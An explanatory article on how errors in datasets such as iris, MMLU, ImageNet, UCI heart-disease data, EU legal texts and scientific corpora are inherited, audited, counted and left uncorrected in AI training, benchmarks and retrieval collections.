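# Auditing and correcting inherited errors in data used to train and ground AI systems

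## What is an inherited error, and what does an audit measure?

An inherited error is a mistake that a dataset or an AI model takes from the earlier data it was built on. Fresh data are expensive to collect, so dataset builders often copy, merge, trim and rename existing data, and errors in the source tend to carry over. An audit checks such data against something more trustworthy, such as the original documents or an expert's judgment. Its result depends on which records the auditor picks and what the auditor counts as wrong, so two honest audits of the same dataset can report quite different error rates.

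The iris data are a small, well-documented case of inherited error. In 1935 the botanist Edgar Anderson measured the petals and sepals of 150 iris flowers, fifty from each of three species, and in 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published the figures. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) keeps a copy in its Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets that researchers use to test their methods. Bezdek, Keller and colleagues downloaded that copy on September 7, 1998, and found two rows that did not match Fisher's table, as they report in *Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up?* (1999). Row 35 had a petal width of 0.1 cm where Fisher printed 0.2. Row 38 had a sepal width of 3.1 instead of 3.6 and a petal length of 1.5 instead of 1.4. Both faulty rows are identical to row 10, which suggests but does not prove that somebody repeated a line while copying.

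Bezdek and colleagues guessed that a thousand papers had used the data by then. They also knew of other faulty versions, including a textbook with a wrong petal length in row 90, and could not work out which version most authors had used. Horst, Hill and Gorman (2022), in *Palmer Archipelago Penguins Data in the palmerpenguins R Package*, list iris among the datasets built into R and scikit-learn, two standard tools for teaching statistics and machine learning. R had Fisher's numbers, but scikit-learn did not until version 0.20.0, of September 25, 2018, when its release notes listed a fix for "two wrong data points" (scikit-learn, 2018). So for years, students doing the same exercise in Python and R could be using different data. The documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_iris* adds that the repaired version matches R but not UCI. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris*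 page instead has a note giving the correct values for both rows.

Three wrong numbers out of 600 probably never overturned a conclusion, although Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, point out that accuracy figures from different versions of iris are not strictly comparable. Other datasets have inherited more errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, and found that later ones repeated the mistakes of earlier ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) examines derivative datasets, which are built from the records, labels or categories of an earlier dataset, in this case the photograph collection ImageNet. The study used only images on which two quite different models agreed. On ImageNet itself, the models'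 shared answer seldom conflicted with carefully rechecked labels. On the derivative datasets, it conflicted with the supplied labels 1.7 to 5.8 times as often. If the models behave alike on both, the excess is a minimum count of wrong labels.

### Where an error can sit

A dataset consists of records. In the iris dataset, each record is a flower, and its species is the label, the answer that a model has to predict from the measurements. Both faulty UCI rows have the right species. The file's error rate is therefore 1.3% if we count records (2 of 150), 0.5% if we count measurements (3 of 600), and zero if we count labels. Papers differ in which unit they count. *CURED* (2026), which describes a tool for damaging tables on purpose and then cleaning them, reports the share of table cells in error. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) counts whole questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice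 exam for language models that covers 57 subjects.

Suppose a firm owns 1,000 scanned pages, and its clerks labeled each one years ago as a letter, a memo, an invoice or a form. On 80 of the pages they chose the wrong label even though the right one was on the list, and nobody at the firm knows about these errors.

A developer who wants a program to sort new pages would normally split the 1,000 into three sets. The model learns from a training set of, say, 700 pages. The developer compares versions of the model on a validation set of 150 and keeps the best one. The developer holds back the remaining 150 pages, the test set, until the end and publishes the model's score on them. The model can learn something false from a wrong label in the training set, and a wrong label in the validation set can lead the developer to choose a worse version. In the test set, a wrong label makes a right answer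 count as wrong. If the test set has its proportional share of 12 wrong labels, a flawless model scores 92%, and a model that has learned the clerks' habits may score higher. Something similar happened on MMLU, where Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions that Gema and colleagues checked, and joint first once they removed the faulty ones.

Falsehoods can enter an AI system's answers through retrieval as well as training. Many systems search a set of documents, called a retrieval collection, when they receive a question, and base the answer on the passages they find. Somebody can correct a falsehood in that collection by editing the file that contains it, and the falsehood does harm only when the search returns that file. A falsehood learned in training is spread across the model's internal numbers, so there is no single line to correct.

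When it does, the effect on a model's answers can be large. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) scored models by the share of answers that matched current facts minus the share that matched a benchmark's old answer key. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with supporting passages, Qwen2.5-7B scored +2.7 percentage points without the passages and −12.2 with them. The passages came with the benchmark rather than from a live search, but retrieval also depends on models following the text they are given over what they learned in training.

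### Four faults that go by one name

A label error is a label that fails the stated criteria for its record. A simple example is an invoice labeled as a letter, which is corrected by changing the label. MMLU's virology section has many label errors. Of 100 questions that Gema and colleagues sampled from it, 57 had some fault, including about 30 for which the answer key gave the wrong option.

A hand-drawn map among the firm's pages doesn't meet the criteria for any label on the list, so changing its label from "form" to "memo" wouldn't correct the error. Either the list needs a new category or the page has to be removed. Multiple-choice exam questions can also lack a correct option. Gema and colleagues suspect this happened because someone cut the options from five to four and removed the right one.

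Some pages fit two categories, such as an invoice that a supplier typed out as a letter. Either label is correct, but a test that accepts only one penalizes a model for giving the other. Land and Bikel would tolerate such pages in training data, where the noise averages out over many examples, but they consider them poor test questions.

A record can also become wrong because the fact it states has changed. Suppose each of the firm's records also has a field for the sender's current address. The clerk copied it correctly, but the sender has since moved. Comparing the record with the original page would not reveal the error, because the two agree. An auditor would have to check where the sender lives now. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a benchmark from 2023 whose answer key still names China as the most populous country, when the answer is now India. Across five well-known benchmarks,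 they found that between 24% and 64% of the answers were out of date by July 2025, counting only questions whose answers can change over time.

Some faults lie outside the records. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes grading programs that accept "4" but reject "4.00". The data are correct in such a case, so relabeling them would waste effort.

The reported error rate depends on how the auditor sorts these cases. If the firm has 20 pages that fit no category and 30 that fit two, in addition to the 80 wrong labels, an auditor who counts only the wrong labels will report 8% and one who counts all three groups will report 13%. Both rates are correct. Gema and colleagues' figure of 6.49% for the whole of MMLU includes badly worded questions and garbled options as well as wrong labels.

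### Slips and rules

Suppose 30 of the firm's 80 wrong labels are typing mistakes that aren't tied to any particular kind of page. These are random errors. The other 50 occurred because the clerks' instructions said that anything on headed paper was a letter, so the clerks labelled invoices on headed paper as letters. This is a systematic error, a mistake repeated in the same direction.

The difference matters more than the counts. Scattered slips contradict one another, and a model that sees hundreds of correct examples can mostly outvote them. Fifty identical mistakes amount to a lesson. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned pages, notes that a model trained on pervasive, one-directional errors learns the wrong convention and becomes confident in it, which also blunts any error-finding program that relies on that model. Repair runs the other way. Thirty slips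 need thirty separate corrections, while one corrected rule can put right all fifty headed invoices. (The vocabulary can mislead here. *CURED* uses "errors at random" for errors that depend on another column of the table, and the headed-paper mistakes would fall under that name. Its term for patternless slips is "errors completely at random".)

The UCI repository also has a systematic error that affects far more data than the two iris rows. Its heart disease data, from four hospital sites, store each patient's type of chest pain as a code from 1 to 4. The documentation gives 1 as typical angina, the classic chest pain of heart disease, and 4 as no symptoms. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, showed that the codes run the other way. At three of the sites, 93–96% of the patients coded 4 had all three textbook features of angina, and at the fourth, Cleveland, the results of the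 original 1986 study can be reproduced only by reversing the codes. The wrong reading was in use by 1990, and popular copies of the data on other platforms repeat it. Because the error is in the documentation, it misdescribes every patient, yet a count of wrong values in the data would find none. Standard models predict equally well under either reading, which helps to explain how the mistake lasted through decades of use, but anyone who interprets such a model using the documentation will conclude that having no chest pain is a danger sign.

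### What an auditor checks against

An auditor needs a reference standard to compare a label with before calling it wrong. The standard for the iris data is Fisher's printed table, and for the firm it would be written definitions of the four categories, applied by an experienced archivist.

Reference standards have faults too. Gema and colleagues measured how far three of their annotators agreed on whether a question was faulty, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators scored 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology. For one MMLU question, on perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, one respectable source supported the benchmark's answer and another conflicted with it. Jiang and colleagues took their "current facts" from an automated web search. When people checked a sample of 105 of its answers, about 90% faithfully reflected the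 evidence the search had found, so some of the aging they report may be due to errors in the search rather than in the benchmark.

### Counting, finding and repairing

Lacking time to check all 1,000 pages, the archivist draws 100 at random and finds 8 wrong labels. The best estimate of the error rate is 8%. Another draw might have produced 5 or 11, and a 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 4.1% to 15.0% here, or between 41 and 150 wrong labels in the whole archive. If many archivists each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Pattabhi used the same formula on published papers. Of 32 that stated which way a type of chest pain pointed, 25 (78%) had it backward, with an interval from 61% to 89%. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't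 correct the errors introduced when an archivist misreads the definitions or takes the top 100 pages off the pile.

Even with a random sample, the error rate may need adjusting before it applies to the whole dataset. Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found that more than 9% of those 5,700 were faulty. After adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, they estimated that 6.49% of the full exam's questions were faulty.

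The archivist now has a fair idea of how bad the labels are and has found 8 of the 80 bad ones. Correcting those 8 lowers the error rate from 8% to 7.2%. A random sample is the right way to estimate how many errors there are, but a very slow way to find them, because it turns up bad labels only at the rate they occur in the data.

Finding them calls for a search aimed at suspicious records. Suppose a program compares each label with a model's prediction and flags 50 pages.

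| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that are wrong, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of wrong records that the program flagged, here 40 of 80, or 50%. An archivist who reads only the flagged pages can work out the precision but not the recall, because the missed errors are among the 950 unread pages. The flagged pages don't give the archive's error rate either, because the program selected them as likely to be wrong. Checking a random sample of the unflagged pages as well would let the archivist estimate both recall and the error rate.

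Land and Bikel's results show that an audit can have high precision and still miss many faulty items. They compared the answers of 114 models to flag doubtful items in seven benchmarks, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabeled or had no clear single answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But they flagged only 874 of 19,164 items, so the rest was about 21 times as large, and on these rounded figures the flagged list caught only a little over half of the faulty items. Even that share is approximate, because another language model judged which items were faulty.

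Repair is a separate task. Someone has to decide on the right label, change it in the file and get the change to everyone who holds a copy. Gema and colleagues found hundreds of faulty questions in MMLU and published their findings as a new dataset, but did not replace the answers in MMLU itself. The exact errors in the two bad iris rows have been public knowledge since the 1990s. mlxtend, another Python library, offers both a "corrected" and a "uci" version of the iris dataset, and loads "uci" by default.

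## Why do known errors stay in widely used datasets?

Researchers have known for years about label errors in ImageNet, a far larger dataset than iris. ImageNet's standard version sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has a validation set of 50,000 images on which developers test their models. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess matches the label. Researchers have relabeled all or part of the validation set at least five times since 2020, yet most papers still use the labels from 2012, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. One reason is that scores on new labels would not be comparable with a decade of published scores. Many copies of the dataset also have nobody responsible for them, and some classes lack a workable definition for correcting their labels.

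Many of the errors come from how the labels were collected. The builders of ImageNet retrieved pictures with a search query for each class, then showed them to crowd workers with little training. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the workers only confirmed or rejected the proposed label. A worker asked whether a photograph of a desk shows a computer mouse will say yes even if a keyboard and a phone lie beside the mouse. The photograph is then labeled "mouse", and a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong.

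### The 2026 relabeling

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes ReImageNet, a new set of labels for the whole validation set. Researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, and gave them 97 groups of related classes. Before labeling a class, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition. The annotator then drew a box around each object from any of the 1,000 classes, with suggestions from two AI models on the screen. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared the results.

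The researchers had expected to settle the labeling rules in advance, but had to keep changing them. At first the annotators labeled every object they could find. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognizable only from their surroundings, so the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. The researchers then changed the rule to labeling what stands out on first viewing. Other questions came up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, so the researchers added tags for imitations and reflections. When they published, they were still applying the final rules to images labeled earlier.

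Even trained annotators left errors in the new labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked the annotators to recheck images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels. This was at an earlier stage of the project, which covered 625 of the classes. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

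ReImageNet reports that about 12% of the 2012 labels, or some 6,000, are wrong. Of the mislabeled images, 4,150 show something from a different class on the list of 1,000. The other 1,886, or 3.8% of the whole set, show nothing from any of the classes, so no label on the list would be correct. Separately, 33.3% of all the images have more than one valid label, and the 2012 label is usually one of them.

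The new labels raised some models' scores much more than others'. On the images with at least one valid label, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that can read images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's training images, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of any gain comes from easier scoring, since the new labels accept any valid class. But on the 2,763 images that show a single class and have the wrong 2012 label, GPT-5.4 is right more often than EVA-02 (46% versus 36%).

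EVA-02 seems to have learned some of the labeling errors. It matched the old label on about 43,940 images, but the published figures imply that at most 42,570 of those labels were right. It therefore reproduced at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrong labels, or about a third, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes. Some of these matches may reflect ordinary confusion between look-alikes, because a snake that people mislabeled can also be hard for a model to identify.

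### Why the counts differ

Another full relabeling, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), produced a set of labels known as ReaL. Its human raters accepted or rejected classes that a group of models had proposed for each image. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked the 2012 labels against both sets and found 11.1% wrong by ReImageNet and 15.7% wrong by ReaL. (Guo left out the 2% of images with an unsure ReImageNet annotation, which may be why the first figure is below 12%.)

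The two relabelings agree on whether the old label is right for 86% of images. But most old labels are right under either relabeling, so two auditors who picked errors at random, at about the same rates, would agree on 77%. Of the 9,858 images whose old label is wrong under at least one relabeling, only 3,008 have a label that is wrong under both.

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from differences in procedure. ReaL's raters could choose only among the proposed classes, and for 6% of images they accepted none, which Guo counts as an error in the old label. ReImageNet's annotators could draw a box around anything they noticed. Procedure also affects the share of images with several valid labels, which was 14.9% in ReaL and 33.3% in ReImageNet, probably because ReImageNet's annotators began by labeling everything they could find. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*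 (2024) lists another estimate, that about 20% of labels are wrong, from a project that combined error-finding software with crowd workers.

### How the errors pass to other test sets

Some later test sets, such as ImageNet-C, reuse ImageNet's validation images and so inherit every wrong label. Others collect new images but keep ImageNet's list of classes, which avoids the old images' wrong labels but can still carry over confusion between classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, and any test set with the same list has the same problem.

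*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* estimates the errors in six test sets that have new images. The two models whose shared answers the study compares with the labels are GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and only conflicts beyond the rate on ImageNet count as wrong labels:

minimum number of wrong labels = (conflict rate on the test set − conflict rate on ImageNet) × number of images on which the models agree

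ImageNet-V2 replicates the validation set with 10,000 new photographs, and the models agreed on 6,801 of them. The formula gives (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801, or 436 wrong labels.

| Test set | Images | Conflict rate on ImageNet | Conflict rate on the test set | Minimum wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 (5.8%) |
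| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 (2.3%) |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 (2.2%) |

The ImageNet rate varies from row to row because the researchers used only the classes in each test set. The results are minimums because they exclude every image on which the models disagreed.

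They are minimums only if the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets of images. That is doubtful for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and for ImageNet-A, whose builders chose photographs that a classifier had got wrong. If both models make the same mistake on a drawing, the formula counts its correct label as wrong. The comparison also favors ImageNet, because its corrected labels accept any valid class, while the other test sets usually accept just one. Pictures with two valid labels probably account for some of the excess.

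### Tests made from the images that models get wrong

When models approach the top score on a test, developers often build a harder one by keeping only the images that models still get wrong. However, a correct answer also counts as wrong when the label is wrong, so this filter collects mislabeled images along with hard ones.

Guo measured the effect by running hundreds of such filters on ImageNet's validation set and using ReImageNet to check what came through. One very strict filter kept the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Of the survivors with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label. A formula links this figure to the error rate of the full set:

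θ = πc / f

Here π is the error rate before filtering, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that the filter keeps, f is the share of all images that it keeps, and θ is the error rate among the images kept. With π at 11.1%, c at about 21% and f at about 3.8%, θ is 61%. These figures imply that the filter kept only about 1.6% of the correctly labeled images. A filter raises the error rate whenever it removes a larger share of the correctly labeled images than of the wrongly labeled ones. In Guo's tests, the error rate grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images kept halved.

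Of the images the filter kept, only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 models could name, which is what such a filter is supposed to find. For 71% of the images it kept, at least one model had named something that was in the picture.

ImageNet-Hard, a published test set, has the same problem. Its builders kept images that the CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the rest were still faulty, but did not explain how they got that figure. About half of the test set comes from ImageNet's validation images, and according to ReImageNet's labels, the answer key has no correct answer for 32% of those.

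ImageNet-A is an exception. A volunteer labeled a sample of 200 of its images for Guo without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the volunteer could decide on, 10% were mislabeled, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The volunteer could not decide on the other 60, so the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

The filter used to build ImageNet-A restricted the classifier's answers to 200 classes. When Guo ran a similar filter on ImageNet, it kept very few images, but only 24.1% of them had wrong labels, compared with the 60.4% expected from the results of other filters for one this strict. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the error rate was again close to the expected rate, so the restriction had made the filter look stricter than it was. ImageNet-A's builders also had people select clear pictures of single objects from the images that passed the filter.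 Guo did not repeat this step, which may well have removed many of the remaining errors, but nobody has measured how many.

### Why the old labels remain in use

Scores on ReImageNet can't be compared directly with scores on the 2012 labels, so anyone who switches has to retest older models before comparing them with new ones. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, add that companies have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look good, and that the people who built the test have reputations to protect. They base this on earlier literature and did not measure how much these motives matter. They also point out that replacing a test is easier than replacing training data, because developers can run existing models on the new version without retraining them. Restoring comparability is therefore inconvenient but feasible for models that are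 still available.

It is also unclear which labels should replace the old ones, because ImageNet's classes often don't match their definitions. The class names come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. WordNet defines another class as ears of grain, but most of its pictures show corn on the cob and other forms of corn. An auditor could mark most of that class's labels wrong, or rename the class and mark most of them right. ReImageNet's annotators generally preferred to rename. That keeps more images usable, but a mistake in a new definition affects every picture in the class, and definitions based on the validation images may not fit the training images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* also describes duplicate images in the training and validation sets,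 with a different label on each copy.

Known errors can stay in a dataset because nobody maintains it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) notes that datasets often get no further audits or maintenance after release. San Joaquin and colleagues mention tests whose developers have abandoned them, leaving nobody even to post a warning. ImageNet's maintainers have made large changes, but these dealt with offense and privacy and did not correct the kind of label error that the relabelings found. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2019 the maintainers removed over 600,000 images in potentially offensive categories of people, and that in 2021 they blurred faces that appeared incidentally.

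### Copies that outlast a withdrawal

A maintainer can change only the copies they control, so people may keep using a dataset even after its owner withdraws it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analyzed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of the collections, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, went offline in 2019 after an investigation into how their creators had gathered the images. In a 20% sample of papers, they still found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers from 2020, counting derivatives. That suggests several hundred uses in that year, and the researchers consider their counts lower bounds.

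Derivative datasets kept much of the withdrawn material in circulation. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two datasets with its images were still available. They also found five available datasets with images from MS-Celeb-1M and about 20 online repositories of models trained on it. Luccioni and colleagues report that somebody uploaded the original MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft took it down. Five of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues studied were attempts to clean up MS-Celeb-1M, which was known to contain many errors. Each produced another dataset and left the errors in the original.

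The owners also gave users little guidance. Microsoft told the press that "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website gave no explanation. The builders of Tiny Images, another withdrawn collection, published their reasons and asked people to delete their copies. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, popular datasets derived from it, stayed in use, and Luccioni and colleagues found no systematic effort to re-examine such derivatives. Most of these withdrawals concerned privacy or offensive content rather than accuracy. A corrected label file would have to reach the same scattered copies, and would probably attract less attention than a withdrawal.

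Scientific journals have a routine for retracting articles, but *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* describes dataset retraction as "rarely implemented". A notice on the page where people used to find the data would help. Longjohn and colleagues reproduce one from the website Papers with Code stating that nobody should use the Tiny Images dataset.

When a dataset is taken down without a notice explaining why, researchers may keep using it. Kaggle, a site where anyone can share datasets, recently had a collection of photographs that supposedly showed people having strokes. Some were of people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping, and others were of celebrities. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense". Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that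 Kaggle took it down only after a dental journal complained that four of the pictures infringed its copyright. The page now returns an error message with no explanation, and researchers have continued to use the images.

Another stroke dataset on Kaggle, a table of health measurements, is still online. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined it along with a diabetes dataset from the same site and could not establish when, where or how either was collected. They found 125 studies that had built medical prediction models from the two datasets, and evidence that three of the models were in clinical use. In July 2026, researchers defended their use of the stroke dataset in a new paper by calling it "widely adopted" and citing more than 100 research articles that used it, a number they took from Barnett and colleagues' warning against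 the dataset.

### The case for leaving the labels alone

There are good reasons to keep a test's labels fixed. A test is useful partly because everyone uses the same one, and scores would not be comparable if the labels changed every year. The iris data became confusing when corrected and uncorrected versions circulated under one name. Replacement labels also have faults. ReImageNet's annotators were mostly not specialists in the animals they had to tell apart, they shared a European background, and suggestions from models may have influenced them.

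Correcting labels also changes model rankings less than one might expect. Guo rescored the models on the images in the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard that contain an ImageNet class, counting a prediction as correct only if ReImageNet's annotators had found that class in the picture. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The old labels usually give much the same answer about which of several similar classifiers is best.

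ImageNet's original labels are less reliable for comparing different kinds of model. In Kisel and colleagues' tests on 625 classes, EVA-02 led GPT-4o by 13.7 points with the original labels and by 7.7 with the new ones, so almost half of the apparent gap came from the labels and the scoring. The original labels also become less informative as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that by 2020, progress on the original labels still tracked progress on the better ones, but less closely than before, and the best models' answers had begun to satisfy human raters more often than the original labels did. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a review which found that nearly half of the models' remaining mistakes were other valid labels.

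Developers can use corrected labels without discarding the old ones. Guo recommends that they report accuracy on the corrected labels next to the original figure, so that results can still be compared with older work. San Joaquin and colleagues propose giving each version of a test its own permanent identifier, so that readers can tell which labels were used to calculate a score.

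## How do errors persist in web text and retrieval collections?

Language models learn largely from web text, which has no labels for an auditor to check. A false statement on a web page looks like any other sentence, and nobody can spot it without knowing the subject or having a better source. "Vegetative electron microscopy" stood out only because it is odd. Microscopists use *scanning* electron microscopy, and there is no vegetative kind. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) report in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that the phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar by April 2025.

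### From a misread page to the language models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has two likely origins. One is a two-column page in a 1959 article, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, suggested this explanation, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the phrase to faulty scans of two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

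The other likely origin is a mistranslation. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two papers from Iran used the English phrase in 2017 and 2019. A reader commenting on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Language Hat, points out that some papers have "vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". SEM is the usual abbreviation for a scanning electron microscope, so those authors probably meant the right technique but used the wrong English word. A mistranslation therefore explains the papers better than the misread page does.

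Language models can't have introduced the phrase, because the earliest model known to produce it, OpenAI's GPT-3, came out in 2020. They may have spread it, since it became more common in the 2020s, but nobody has shown that it entered the later papers through a chatbot rather than through earlier papers or the same mistranslation.

Publishers were slow to correct the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In November 2022, a Russian chemist reported it in a paper on PubPeer, a site where scientists criticize published papers. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, and MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in another. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a third paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. None of these steps changed the faulty scans or the copies of the papers elsewhere on the web.

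### Dating the phrase in the models

To find out when the phrase entered the models, Snoswell and colleagues gave successive models snippets of the 1950s papers and looked at how each one completed them. Language models are trained to predict the next word, so their completions are evidence of what their training text contained. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase, and the researchers estimated that these were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

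They then compared what was known about each model's training data. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper. Many developers no longer publish such details.

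The dating is not certain, because GPT-2 may have been trained on the phrase without memorizing it. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger, and larger models memorize more of their training data. The test also doesn't show which document a model learned the phrase from. The prompts came from the misread papers, so a model that completes them with the phrase may only be reproducing text from a bad scan, and might never use the phrase when writing about microscopes.

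The test also works only for errors people already know about. Even those are awkward to remove, because a filter that deleted every page containing "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

### Measuring errors in a web corpus

To estimate how common such errors are, an auditor needs a long list of known mistakes to look up. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) uses official corrections as its list. When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a separate document that gives the right wording. The original publication stays unchanged, and only a later consolidated version combines the two.

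Gracia first audited EurlexResources, a public collection of EU legislation for training legal language models. The audit started with 3,847 corrections to French, Italian or English texts. The collection included the relevant law for 2,960 of them, and a text search could tell the wrong wording from the right one for 2,082 of those. The wrong wording remained in 1,989 of these 2,082 cases, or 95.5%. This is the share of known errors that survived, not the share of legal text that is wrong.

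Many of the corrections are minor. In a random sample of 100 surviving errors, 46 (95% interval 37 to 56) affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without the scope changes, which are the most debatable, the number falls to 20. In one serious error, the French version of a directive on working time in road transport requires employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

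The next audit searched for the same kind of error in the 599 million Italian and French pages of FineWeb-2, a training collection drawn from the web. For each correction with possible matches, a reader opened up to five pages in random order and stopped at the first that repeated the mistake. At least 124 of 1,764 known errors (7.0%) appeared in the collection, 113 of them outside EU websites. The true number is probably higher, because a search can miss copies with slightly different wording. Gracia had first tried to estimate how widely the errors circulate, but dropped that measurement after it failed its accuracy check twice.

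Journals sometimes retract (withdraw) published papers, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

These figures are less certain than their precision implies. One AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and classifying, and a law student checked only a few examples. The search rule for the legal collection failed its first accuracy check, with 24 of 30 cases right, and passed with 30 of 30 after Gracia rewrote it. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. Still, the main legal result is unsurprising, because Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents checked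 for them.

Showing that the errors change models' answers is harder. Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and had five models answer them without any documents. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the wrong one (45%, interval 31% to 60%), so the models did about as well as chance. In a separate test, a model trained on a larger legal collection that includes EurlexResources preferred the wrong wording in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the model it was built from. The errors are clearly in the training data, but this comparison gives no sign that training on the legal collection made the model more likely to repeat them.

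### Retracted papers in AI answers

Several studies have tested whether AI systems recognize retracted research. Some used models without web access, which have to rely on their training. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 well-known papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. They gave GPT-4o mini the title and abstract of each paper and asked it 30 times to judge the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

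That might only mean that the model had the information but didn't mention it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked models directly whether papers had been retracted. The test covered 161 of the same papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. Their answers often said that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they were relying on the text they were given rather than on information from training.

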